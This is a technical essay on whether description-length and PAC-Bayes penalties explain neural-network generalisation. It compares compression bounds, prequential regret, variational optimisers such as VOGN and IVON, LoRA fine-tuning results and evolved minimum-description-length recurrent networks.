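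For MNIST, n is 60,000, and with δ = 0.05 the logarithm adds only 9.2 nats. Blier and Ollivier's variational code took 22.2 kbits. If half of that describes the weights, the KL term is 11.1 kbits, or 7,694 nats, and the bound allows a gap of about 25 percentage points between training and test error. Their network misclassified 1.8% of the test digits. Cutting the KL term to 1 kbit would reduce the allowed gap to about 8 points, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point would require cutting it to about 4 bits.

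A tighter version of the bound helps when the training error is close to zero. If a network makes no training errors, this version limits the test error to about 12% for a KL term of 11.1 kbits, and to 1.2% for 1 kbit.

Suppose one network makes no training errors and has a KL term of 11.1 kbits, while another gets 5% of the training digits wrong and has a KL term of 1 kbit. The first formula gives a ceiling on the error rate for new digits of 25% for the first network and 13% for the second. But the first network may still be more accurate, getting 2% of new digits wrong while the second gets 5% wrong. If q equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the allowed gap between training and test error is under 1 point, but the network gets about 90% of the digits wrong.

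### Minimising the ceiling

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise a bound of this kind. The networks learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They first trained each network with SGD, then fitted a mean-field Gaussian around the solution. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, so the penalty measured how far training had moved each weight.

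| Hidden layers | Test error after SGD | Test error after minimising the bound | Bound | KL term (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 7.4 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% | 8.6 |
| 2 × 300 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% | 8.4 |
| 2 × 600 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% | 9.4 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% | 12.3 |
| 3 × 600 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 11.3 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 50.8% | 50.3% | over 100% | 290 |

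These were the first bounds below 100% for trained networks with far more weights than examples, and they show that the networks had learned something general. But minimising the bound roughly doubled the test error. Some of the increase comes from testing single noisy draws of the weights, and averaging the predictions from many draws might have reduced the error.

The bound also ranked the networks badly. The three-layer network had the lowest test error both before and after the second stage, but its bound was the second highest. A bound several times the true error can't reliably distinguish networks whose errors differ by half a percentage point.

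The experiment is also close to a test of ordinary variational training. Dziugaite and Roy note that when the training error is near zero, the tighter bound is approximately the training error plus KL/n, which is essentially the form of Hinton and van Camp's objective. Minimising that expression instead gave them similar results. At the solutions in the table, the square-root penalty they mainly used affects the weights about as strongly as a KL coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8 would.

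On random labels, the optimiser failed to find a short code. With two classes, the raw labels take only 55 kbits, but the weights took 290 kbits. Returning every weight to the prior would have reduced the KL term to zero. Training started from a network that had already memorised the labels, and it did not move the weights back to the prior.

### Bounds from compressed networks

A compression program can also supply the KL term. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used a prior that gives a network a probability of about 2^(−L) if its compressed file is L bits long, so the KL term is about L bits, plus a little to state the length. They pruned a small convolutional network for MNIST to 1.5% of its weights and rounded the rest to 16 values, which compressed it to 8.1 KiB. Because the network tolerated some noise in its weights, a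 bits-back argument reduced this to 6.2 KiB (51 kbits), which gave an error bound of 46%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed networks much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) by training in a random subspace and encoding only the coordinates within it. Their CIFAR-10 network used 3,500 coordinates, each with one of seven learned values, and took about 10 kbits to encode. Blier and Ollivier had estimated 92.8 kbits for a similar method, at 32 bits per coordinate. When Lotfi and colleagues used pruning instead of the subspace, the CIFAR-10 network took 58 KB, almost 50 times as much, and the bound on its error was 100%.

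| Upper bound on test error | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Random guessing would get 99.9% of ImageNet wrong, so a bound of 93.5% says little about how well a network performs.

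The compressed sizes do change with the structure of the problem. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions exploit, its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet cut the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. A code can also use the ImageNet network as a starting point, because the receiver can have it before receiving any CIFAR-10 labels.

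Zhou and colleagues also proved that if a training procedure overfits on average, the weights it produces can't have a short average description. They checked this by pruning 56-layer networks that had fitted CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Every network could lose half its weights without getting worse on the training set, even when all the labels were random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster for networks trained on a larger share of random labels.

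Overfitting requires a long description, but a network with a long description may still generalise well. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that networks must be compressible to generalise. Their bounds for image models were tighter for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to predict better. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to language models with nearly a billion weights and found the opposite, with larger models compressing better and getting tighter bounds.

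### Where the tightness comes from

The lowest bounds in the table come mostly from held-out data. For the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the training set, centred the prior on it, and calculated the bound from the remaining images. The final network barely differed from the prior, so the KL term was almost zero, which left an ordinary validation test. With 10,000 held-out images and no penalty for the weights, the standard margin of error is 1.2 points.

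A validation test can estimate error well, but it doesn't show that a short description made the network generalise. The receiver doesn't have the training labels, so a code that uses a prior shaped by them must also count the bits needed to send them. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that only priors chosen without the training labels help explain generalisation.

Those bounds have a different weakness. They consist mostly of a heavily compressed network's error on its own training data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, split the compression bounds into the compressed network's training error and a KL term. The training error was large and grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the test error, while the KL term hardly changed. The 58.2% bound and the 10-kbit description imply that the compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassifies roughly a third of its training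 images, whereas an uncompressed network can fit nearly all of them.

The KL term is probably flat partly because the method uses a fixed number of coordinates with a fixed number of values, which takes about the same number of bits for any dataset. But the trade-off between size and accuracy is real, since the bound is lowest for a network made small at a large loss of accuracy. The bound is therefore more informative about that network than about the one people would use.

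### How the shorter code can belong to the worse predictor

One reason a shorter code doesn't guarantee better generalisation is that code length depends on the probabilities given to the correct labels, rather than on the number of errors. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. It makes no errors and needs 0.74 bits per label. Another classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of examples and 0.01 on the rest. It has a 5% error rate but needs only 0.35 bits per label. The first classifier could achieve both a shorter code and fewer errors than the second by becoming more confident, but only if its model allows that.

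Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that Bayesian and description-length methods can keep a higher error than the best classifier available to them, however much data they are given. In their construction, some examples are noisier than others, but the model uses the same noise level for all of them. One response is SafeBayes, which strengthens the complexity penalty, and another is to use a model that can represent the varying noise. Neither restores a general guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which of a network's assumptions are wrong.

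Even when its probabilities are sensible, the exact Bayesian code is also subject to the catch-up phenomenon that affects the prequential code. The marginal likelihood determines the code's length, and it includes early mistakes that the trained model would no longer make. Statisticians often use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the standard reason, which is that the marginal likelihood balances a model's fit against its complexity.

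Suppose a large network needs 3.3 bits for each of the first 1,000 labels and 0.1 bits for each one after that, while a small network needs 1 bit for each of the first 1,000 and 0.3 bits for each one after. After 10,000 labels, the small network has the shorter code, at 3,700 bits compared with 4,200, but the large network now predicts new labels much better. After 50,000 labels, the large network also has the shorter code, at 8,200 bits compared with 15,700.

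*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) showed that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation when it is used to choose an architecture. Using it to set hyperparameters, such as the width of the prior, can cause underfitting or overfitting. As a partial remedy, Lotfi proposed a conditional marginal likelihood, which counts only the bits needed to encode the later labels given the earlier ones. In the example, leaving out the bits for the first 1,000 of 10,000 labels gives 900 bits for the large network and 2,700 for the small one, which ranks the two networks correctly. But like a prior trained on part of the data, this method leaves some labels uncounted, so the result is not the length of a code for the whole training set.

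Zhang and Louis offer some evidence in favour of the marginal likelihood. They calculated a PAC-Bayes bound from the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. This bound correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, a clothing dataset and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and it fell with test error as the training sets grew. A well-known PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same value for all three datasets.

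These results don't contradict Lotfi, because comparing datasets under one architecture is a different task from choosing between architectures for one dataset. Zhang and Louis also estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, an idealised model of very wide networks, so their bound can't distinguish between optimisers or reflect the features a particular network learns.

Normalisation layers create a problem for any penalty on the weights themselves, because they allow the weights to grow without changing the network's predictions. Zhang and Louis proved that two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights differ in size by any factor. A KL term with a fixed Gaussian prior would assign very different description lengths to the two networks, even though their test errors are the same.

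A short code can also lead to the wrong rule when the test data differ from the training data, a case that PAC-Bayes bounds do not cover. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* considers photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a rule based on the bird takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter code until there are 10,000 examples, but it fails when a water bird stands on land. More data does not always fix this, because with a large enough training set the shortest code can include complicated clues that work only where the photographs were taken.

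### How much can a mean-field network learn?

Better evidence that limiting information helps comes from experiments that controlled the limit directly. Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, treated each weight as a noisy communication channel. If the prior has variance σ² and training adds Gaussian noise of variance s², the weight can carry at most

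½ log₂(1 + σ²/s²) bits

of information about the data. Noise as large as the prior's own spread allows half a bit per weight.

When training learns the noise levels, the limit depends on the KL coefficient.

| KL coefficient | Limit per weight (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.014 |

With a penalty coefficient of 1, the limit is about 28 kbits for a network with 62,000 weights, far too little to store CIFAR-10's labels. A million weights could carry 450 kbits, nearly three times what the labels take, so the limit alone doesn't prevent memorisation in large networks. Lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.01 can transform a network's predictions, but it raises the limit by only half. The limit therefore can't be the main reason that weakening the penalty has such a large effect.

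These figures are averages under an assumed distribution of means and variances, so an individual weight can have a much larger KL term. Kunze and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument leads to a bound on test error only if inference is exact, which it is not in their networks.

In their experiments, a convolutional network trained on just 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at fixed noise levels still had a clearly better test likelihood at intermediate levels. It overfitted with little noise and could not make good predictions with a lot. In a second experiment, on reconstructing MNIST digits, larger training sets needed a higher limit.

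Deeper networks could have a higher limit on total bits before they overfitted, so the total was a poor guide to the best setting. Kunze and colleagues concluded that the noise on each weight mattered more, and suggested choosing the limit with held-out data. Their results support restricting information by a tuned amount when data are scarce, but they don't show that the amount that minimises the code length is best.

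### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues report the strongest correlation between a description length and generalisation. They measure the information in the final weights by the prequential regret, which is the prequential code length minus the final network's total loss on the training labels.

Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the weights if the network gives the true labels at least as high a probability as someone would calculate from the training inputs and final weights without knowing the labels. They expect this condition to hold when many different sets of labels would lead to the same weights, but they have no direct way to check it.

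The condition looks doubtful for ordinary training. A network with a million 32-bit weights has far more possible settings than CIFAR-10 has possible labellings, and changing one label changes the gradients, so it will almost certainly change at least one weight. If the weights identify the labels uniquely, the condition requires the network to assign probability 1 to every training label.

Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on the error for a fixed test set, but it can never rule anything out. Its description of a network includes which examples were used for training. Suppose a network gets all 50,000 training images right and all 10,000 test images wrong. A random split would separate the images in exactly this way with probability one divided by the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than a small fraction of that probability, so it allows even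 this worst case, however low the regret.

The case for the regret therefore depends on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The regret correlated about as strongly with the gap for 99 networks on CIFAR-100 as it had on CIFAR-10.

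Many of the networks were similar. The 540 networks came from 27 combinations of depth, weight decay and batch size, repeated with different random seeds and samples of 15,000 images. All were residual networks, and the correlations include only those with training accuracy above 85%. On CIFAR-100, 87 of the 99 networks had the same 34-layer design and differed mainly in dropout or weight decay.

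Much of the correlation between the regret and the gap in loss also follows from how they are calculated, as it does for prequential code length and test accuracy. The regret per label is the average loss on examples the network had not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the test loss minus the same training loss. In these experiments, a network trained on nearly seven-eighths of the data encoded the last eighth of the labels, so its loss on those labels should be close to the final test loss.

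Even a perfect correlation with the generalisation gap would not make the regret a good training penalty, because a network can have a small gap and a high error. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, and all three had a training accuracy below 25%. Their gaps were small because they did badly on both the training and test sets. Since the regret subtracts the training loss, a network can lower it by fitting the training labels less well.

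Yang and colleagues did not train any network to minimise the regret. Doing so would take a lot of compute, because each measurement requires up to 40 successive rounds of training. The full prequential length would be a safer way to compare training recipes, because a poor fit to the training labels does not reduce it.

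## Do newer variational optimisers overturn the verdict?

Newer optimisers overturn one part of the verdict, that variational training fails on large networks. It now often matches ordinary training with little extra computation, and sometimes predicts slightly better. But there is little sign that it does so by finding short codes. The gains probably come mainly from averaging predictions and from the effect of weight noise on training.

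These optimisers keep the mean-field Gaussian posterior and the Gaussian prior of the older methods. They change only how training adjusts the posterior, so their success suggests that poor optimisation caused some of the earlier failures.

### Natural-gradient training

Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the posterior's means and variances move. But moving a weight's mean by 0.1 hardly changes its distribution if the standard deviation is 1, while if it is 0.001, the new distribution barely overlaps the old one. Natural-gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes. For a Gaussian, this means multiplying each mean's gradient by the weight's variance, so for the same gradient, the mean moves further when the variance is larger.

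Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) used this idea to train networks on ImageNet in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*. For each weight, their algorithm, Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN), keeps a running average v of the squared gradients on individual training examples. It multiplies v by the number of examples N and uses the result in Graves's 2011 formula to set the weight's variance. The running average also sets the size of each step for the mean, much as in Adam. This resemblance let them borrow momentum, batch normalisation and learning-rate schedules from ordinary training.

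| Validation accuracy | Adam | Dropout | VOGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 67.9% | 72.2% | 69.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 73.6% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.4% | 65.6% | 67.4% |

SGD reached 67.8% on ImageNet, so VOGN was not the most accurate method on any of the five problems. VOGN was still a large advance on Bayes by Backprop, which reached only 64.6% with LeNet-5 after 800 passes through the data and could not train the other networks.

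VOGN overfitted much less than Adam, but this barely improved its accuracy. With AlexNet and no augmentation, Adam reached 100% training accuracy, 32 percentage points above its validation accuracy. VOGN reduced that gap to 10 points, mostly by fitting the training images less well, and its validation accuracy was 1.1 points higher than Adam's.

Osawa and colleagues did not minimise the true code length either. To account for data augmentation, they multiplied N by 10 on CIFAR-10 and by 5 on ImageNet, which is equivalent to using KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2. They also added a constant to v to keep the noise from growing too large. Widening the prior, which shortens the code for large weights, raised validation accuracy but also increased overfitting.

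### How IVON works

VOGN needs a separate gradient for every training example, which made it two to five times slower than Adam in most of these tests. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed this cost with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It keeps a mean m and a curvature estimate h for each weight, and repeats five steps:

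1. Draw the weight as w = m + sε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and compute the gradient g of the average loss on a batch.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = g(w − m)/s².
3. Move h a small fraction of the way towards ĥ.
4. Move the mean by −α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate, ḡ is a running average of the gradient and δ is the weight decay.
5. Set the standard deviation to s = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of training examples.

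The fourth step resembles Newton's method, which divides the slope of a function by its curvature to jump towards the minimum.

The second step works because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose the loss has slope 1 and curvature 4 at the mean, and s is 0.1. The slope is 1.4 at a draw 0.1 above the mean, which gives ĥ = 14, and 0.6 at a draw 0.1 below, which gives ĥ = −6. The average is 4, the correct curvature, but single estimates are so noisy that IVON has to average them over many thousands of steps.

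Negative estimates could also make h + δ negative, and the variance would then be meaningless. IVON therefore adds a small correction to the third step:

h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ)

The last term prevents h + δ from falling below half its previous value in one step. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) derives this term by treating the valid variances as a curved space and keeping each step inside it.

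Bayes by Backprop uses the same product of gradient and noise but takes an ordinary gradient step on the standard deviation. IVON turns the product into a curvature estimate that controls both the noise and the step size. It needs only one gradient per batch, and *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) puts the overhead of drawing the weights at about 1%.

### Results on large networks

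Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from scratch on web text, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

| Network | AdamW | SGD | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 773 million weights (perplexity, lower is better) | 13.0 | – | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (accuracy) | 75.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |

A perplexity of 12.6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely ones. *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, by the optimiser's developers, Team Approx-Bayes, reports perplexity improvements of about 0.2 to 0.4 over three model sizes, the smallest with 125 million weights.

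Theorems about very wide networks seemed to support the view that mean-field posteriors are too crude for large networks, but these results are hard to reconcile with that view. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, though. On ImageNet, IVON beat AdamW by 2.3 points, but it beat SGD, which is not variational either, by only 0.9.

Later users mostly describe IVON as matching AdamW. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) credits it with comparable accuracy and better uncertainty estimates, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) describes its performance as similar. In *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, Abdennadher and Garner (2026) chose it to add uncertainty estimates to speech networks whose units communicate in pulses.

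IVON did less well in some tests by other groups. It was one of the two least accurate methods in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) tried IVON on a network with only 83 weights and 200 training examples, and training broke down in 14 of 20 runs even with the best settings from an exhaustive search. That paper promotes a rival method, and IVON was designed for much larger networks, but the result suggests that IVON can be hard to tune. No other group seems to have repeated the GPT-2 comparison at the same or a larger size.

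### Averaging or regularisation?

Averaging predictions also helps ordinary networks, so if a gain appears only after averaging many draws of the weights, and not with the mean weights, it is poor evidence that the penalty produced a better network.

Shen and colleagues tested IVON both at its mean weights and by averaging predictions over weights drawn from its posterior. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, SGD scored 74.46%, IVON's mean weights scored 74.51%, and averaging over 64 draws scored 75.14%. About nine-tenths of the improvement over SGD therefore came from averaging, which takes 64 times as much compute per prediction. On the much deeper PreResNet-110, IVON did beat SGD at its mean weights, so averaging can't explain every gain.

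Averaging seems to matter less for accuracy when researchers use IVON to adapt an already trained model. In five cases, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* compared using the mean weights with averaging over eight draws. The accuracies never differed by more than 0.09 points, but averaging cut the calibration error by 11% to 16%.

A gain at the mean weights doesn't show that the description-length penalty caused it, because training with IVON also differs from ordinary training in its noise and step sizes. If the penalty were responsible, the resulting networks should at least have short codes.

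### Are IVON's codes short?

Nobody seems to have published a code length for a network trained with IVON. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a plot of the variational objective under different training settings. Larger learning rates and smaller batches led to lower values, which supports the view that older methods often failed to minimise their own objective. However, the plot compares the settings only with one another, not with the raw-label code.

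A rough estimate is possible from the algorithm itself. IVON's prior for each weight has variance 1/(λδ), and its posterior has variance 1/(λ(h + δ)). The ratio of the two is

r = δ/(h + δ)

so the part of the KL term that pays for precision is

(r − 1 − ln r) / 2 nats per weight

and λ has dropped out. If h is zero, the data say nothing about the weight, r is 1 and the weight adds no bits.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so its raw labels take 12.8 million bits (Mbits), or half a bit for each of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights. Shen and colleagues set δ to 0.00005 and started h at 0.05, a thousand times larger. The table shows what precision alone would add to the code if every weight had the same curvature.

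| Curvature h | Bits per weight | Whole network (Mbits) | Compared with raw labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3δ | 0.5 | 12.8 | 1 times |
| 10δ | 1.1 | 27 | 2.2 times |
| 100δ | 2.6 | 67 | 5.2 times |
| 1,000δ (starting value) | 4.3 | 109 | 8.5 times |

The code would be shorter than the raw labels only if h fell from 1,000δ to below about 3.3δ, and even that would leave no bits for encoding the means or the labels.

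Training could hardly have brought h down that far. At each step, h moves only five millionths of the way towards the new estimate, and the run lasted about 250,000 steps. Even if the new estimates averaged zero, 29% of the starting value would remain at the end. That puts h at about 290δ, which corresponds to 3.4 bits per weight, or 86 Mbits in total, nearly seven times the length of the raw-label code.

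This estimate is only an illustration. The curvature of some weights may be negative on average, which would lower h further. The estimate also describes the posterior that IVON ended with, and part of that posterior's precision is left over from initialisation, as it may have been in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. Widening the noise after training might give a much shorter code for the same network. Still, Shen and colleagues set λ to the number of examples in this run, so the KL term nominally had its full weight. If the estimate is even roughly right, IVON got good accuracy on ImageNet without coming close to the shortest code, since leaving every weight at the prior and predicting all classes equally would take only 12.8 Mbits.

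Language modelling is different because the text contains far more information than the weights. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so sending a token takes 15.6 bits without a model and 3.7 bits with a model at a perplexity of 12.6. Sending all 773 million weights at 32 bits each would take about 25 billion bits, and saving 12 bits per token makes up for that after about 2 billion tokens. Team Approx-Bayes report 49.2 billion tokens of training data. The variationally trained network therefore compresses its training text well, but so does the one trained with AdamW, which needs only 0.045 bits more per token. With so much text, there is also little overfitting for a penalty to prevent.

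### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning on a small dataset is a more natural use for a description-length penalty, because overfitting is a real danger and the receiver can already have the pretrained model. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) combined IVON with LoRA in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains only pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to a selected weight matrix.

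One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. It compared IVON with AdamW and with BLoB, which uses Bayes by Backprop to train LoRA.

| Method | Accuracy, mean weights | Accuracy, average of 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | – |
| BLoB | 80.1% | 78.4% |
| IVON | 80.8% | 80.7% |

IVON's gain of 1.3 points appears at the mean weights, so averaging didn't cause it. The gain was larger where data were scarce, averaging 2.3 points on the three datasets that Cong and colleagues class as small and 0.2 on the three larger ones. Hinton and van Camp would have predicted this pattern. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) had reported a larger gain of 2.8 points with the 7-billion-weight Llama-2.

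However, the KL term had almost no weight in these runs. Cong and colleagues set λ to 500,000 or 1 million. Training lasted 5,000 steps with eight examples each, so the network saw at most 40,000 different examples, and the datasets were even smaller. WinoGrande-S, a set of questions with two possible answers, has 640 training examples. Dividing 640 by a λ of 500,000 gives a KL coefficient of about 0.0013.

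At full strength, the penalty would probably have stopped the network from learning anything. The labels of WinoGrande-S take only 640 bits, while LoRA trains about 2.3 million weights here. Dividing the bits equally leaves less than 0.0003 bits per weight.

The results on that dataset also show how weak the baseline was. Guessing between two answers takes 1 bit per label. AdamW's network needed 4.7 bits for each new label, because it was often confidently wrong. IVON's mean weights needed 2.1 bits, and averaging 10 draws reduced this to 1.5. IVON overfitted less than AdamW, but encoding new labels with its predictions still took more bits than guessing, even though 72.5% of the predictions were correct.

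Cong and colleagues tuned AdamW's learning rate but gave it no weight decay, and they ran every method for 5,000 steps, or over 60 passes through WinoGrande-S. Stopping earlier or adding an ordinary penalty might have closed some of the gap. IVON's results also include a step after training that deletes the 10% of weights with the most noise. This improved calibration considerably and sometimes raised accuracy a little.

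In another experiment, they left out the deletion step. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, on seven language-understanding tasks and predicted with the mean weights. The average score rose from 87.6 to 88.1. AdamW again had no weight decay, and λ was 5 million, well above the size of any training set.

Researchers now often treat λ as a noise control rather than a count of examples. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* uses a small λ to make a language model try more varied answers during reinforcement learning. When Cong and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on unfamiliar science and mathematics questions, raising λ fivefold after training improved its average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9%. Tuning λ this way may be sensible, but it gives up the link between the objective and message length.

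### Noise and flat minima

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the better predictions to how noise affects the path of training. Suppose the loss for a single weight is a parabola with curvature a. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − αa, where α is the learning rate. If a exceeds 2/α, the distance grows. In deep networks, the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training to about 2/α and then stay near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

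Noise in the weights lowers the limit. If training averages the gradient over n draws with noise variance s², and the slope at the mean is g, the loss falls on average only when

a + a³s²/(ng²) < 2/α

With a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, the curvature limit is 20. If s is 0.1, g is 1 and training uses one draw per step, the limit falls to 10. The noise therefore pushes training out of sharply curved regions where ordinary gradient descent could stay.

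Ghosh and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding noise of a fixed size to the weights and learning only the means. All three networks reached flatter solutions and higher test accuracy than with plain gradient descent. Because the noise size was fixed, the objective could not reward or penalise precision, so the improvement did not depend on a description-length penalty. Fixed noise had also helped in Graves's speech-recognition experiments.

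Ghosh and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their baseline lacked the noise that small batches add to SGD, which may lead to flatter solutions. The gain over a normal training run could therefore be smaller than they reported.

Their results on the number of draws are harder to explain by code length. In the example above, averaging the gradient over four draws instead of one raises the limit from 10 to about 13.6, and in their experiments more draws also led to sharper solutions. But more draws also give a more accurate gradient for the variational objective. If flatness improves the predictions, some of the benefit comes from estimating that objective's gradient less accurately.

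A flat solution can have a shorter code, since its weights tolerate more noise. But sharpness measures the curvature in only one direction. Halving the curvature saves half a bit for a weight whose posterior is much narrower than the prior, so flattening one direction out of 25.6 million would hardly change the length of the code.

*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) proposes a different effect of the noise. Label smoothing is a common technique that discourages overconfidence by replacing a label such as "certainly a cat" with "very probably a cat". According to the paper, variational training does something similar automatically, and the amount of smoothing varies between examples.

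The step size is another possible cause, since dividing by the curvature makes IVON a different optimiser from AdamW even without noise. Osawa and colleagues' ImageNet results count against this explanation, at least for VOGN. Without weight noise, VOGN reached 65.8% accuracy, below Adam's 66.4%. With noise it reached 67.4%, though some of that gain may come from averaging over draws at test time. Noise didn't help K-FAC, which uses a more detailed estimate of the curvature and reached 66.6% without weight noise and 66.4% with it.

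## Do description-length penalties work when they are not variational?

Some non-variational penalties have clearly improved generalisation, but only on small artificial tasks with a short exact solution. On images and text, they mostly make networks smaller without making them more accurate. These methods are a useful control because they penalise exact weights instead of distributions over weights. If they worked well on all these tasks, the variational form would be the obvious explanation for why variational penalties rarely improve generalisation.

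### Writing each weight as a fraction

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, minimised the length of a two-part code for small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. The code stores each weight as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. A whole number with b binary digits takes 2b + 1 bits: b ones, a zero to mark where they end, and the digits themselves. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 13 bits: 1 for the sign, 5 for the 2 and 7 for the 5.

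| Weight | As a fraction | Code length (bits) | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |

An L2 penalty adds up squared weights, as weight decay does, so it penalises the weight 1 about 2,000 times as heavily as 0.02234. The fraction code penalises 0.02234 more heavily than 1. It also stops a network from storing a lot of information in the digits of one small weight, which L2 would hardly penalise. Because each weight has its own precision, the code avoids the waste Hinton and van Camp saw in giving every weight the same number of digits.

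The code also describes the architecture, including the number of units, their connections and their activation functions. A unit's activation function adds no bits if it is linear and 8 bits if it is a step function. Variational codes usually leave out the architecture.

Gradient descent can't minimise a code length of this kind, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on 125,000 networks, divided into 250 groups. At each step, the algorithm picks two networks from a group, copies the one with the shorter total code, alters the copy at random, and replaces the other network with it. The alteration may add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight or an activation function. A run of 25,000 generations produces about 3 billion candidates.

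### Networks evolved from random ones

The tasks used simple artificial languages such as aⁿbⁿ, in which a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained standard recurrent networks by gradient descent in 84 configurations, with an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values) or no penalty. They used test results to choose the best network of each kind. The table shows the average number of bits per symbol on new data after training on 500 strings, or 400 sums for binary addition.

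| Task | Best possible | Evolved network | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.510 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.554 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.636 |
| Matched brackets | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.930 |
| Binary addition | 0 | 0 | 0.721 |

Accuracy hides much of this difference. On aⁿbⁿ, the best standard network got 99.8% of the predictable symbols right. But a network that always predicted b would score about the same, because it would be wrong only at the end of each string, and the test strings have over 500 b's on average. The evolved network has one hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. It is so simple that Lan and colleagues could prove it works for every n.

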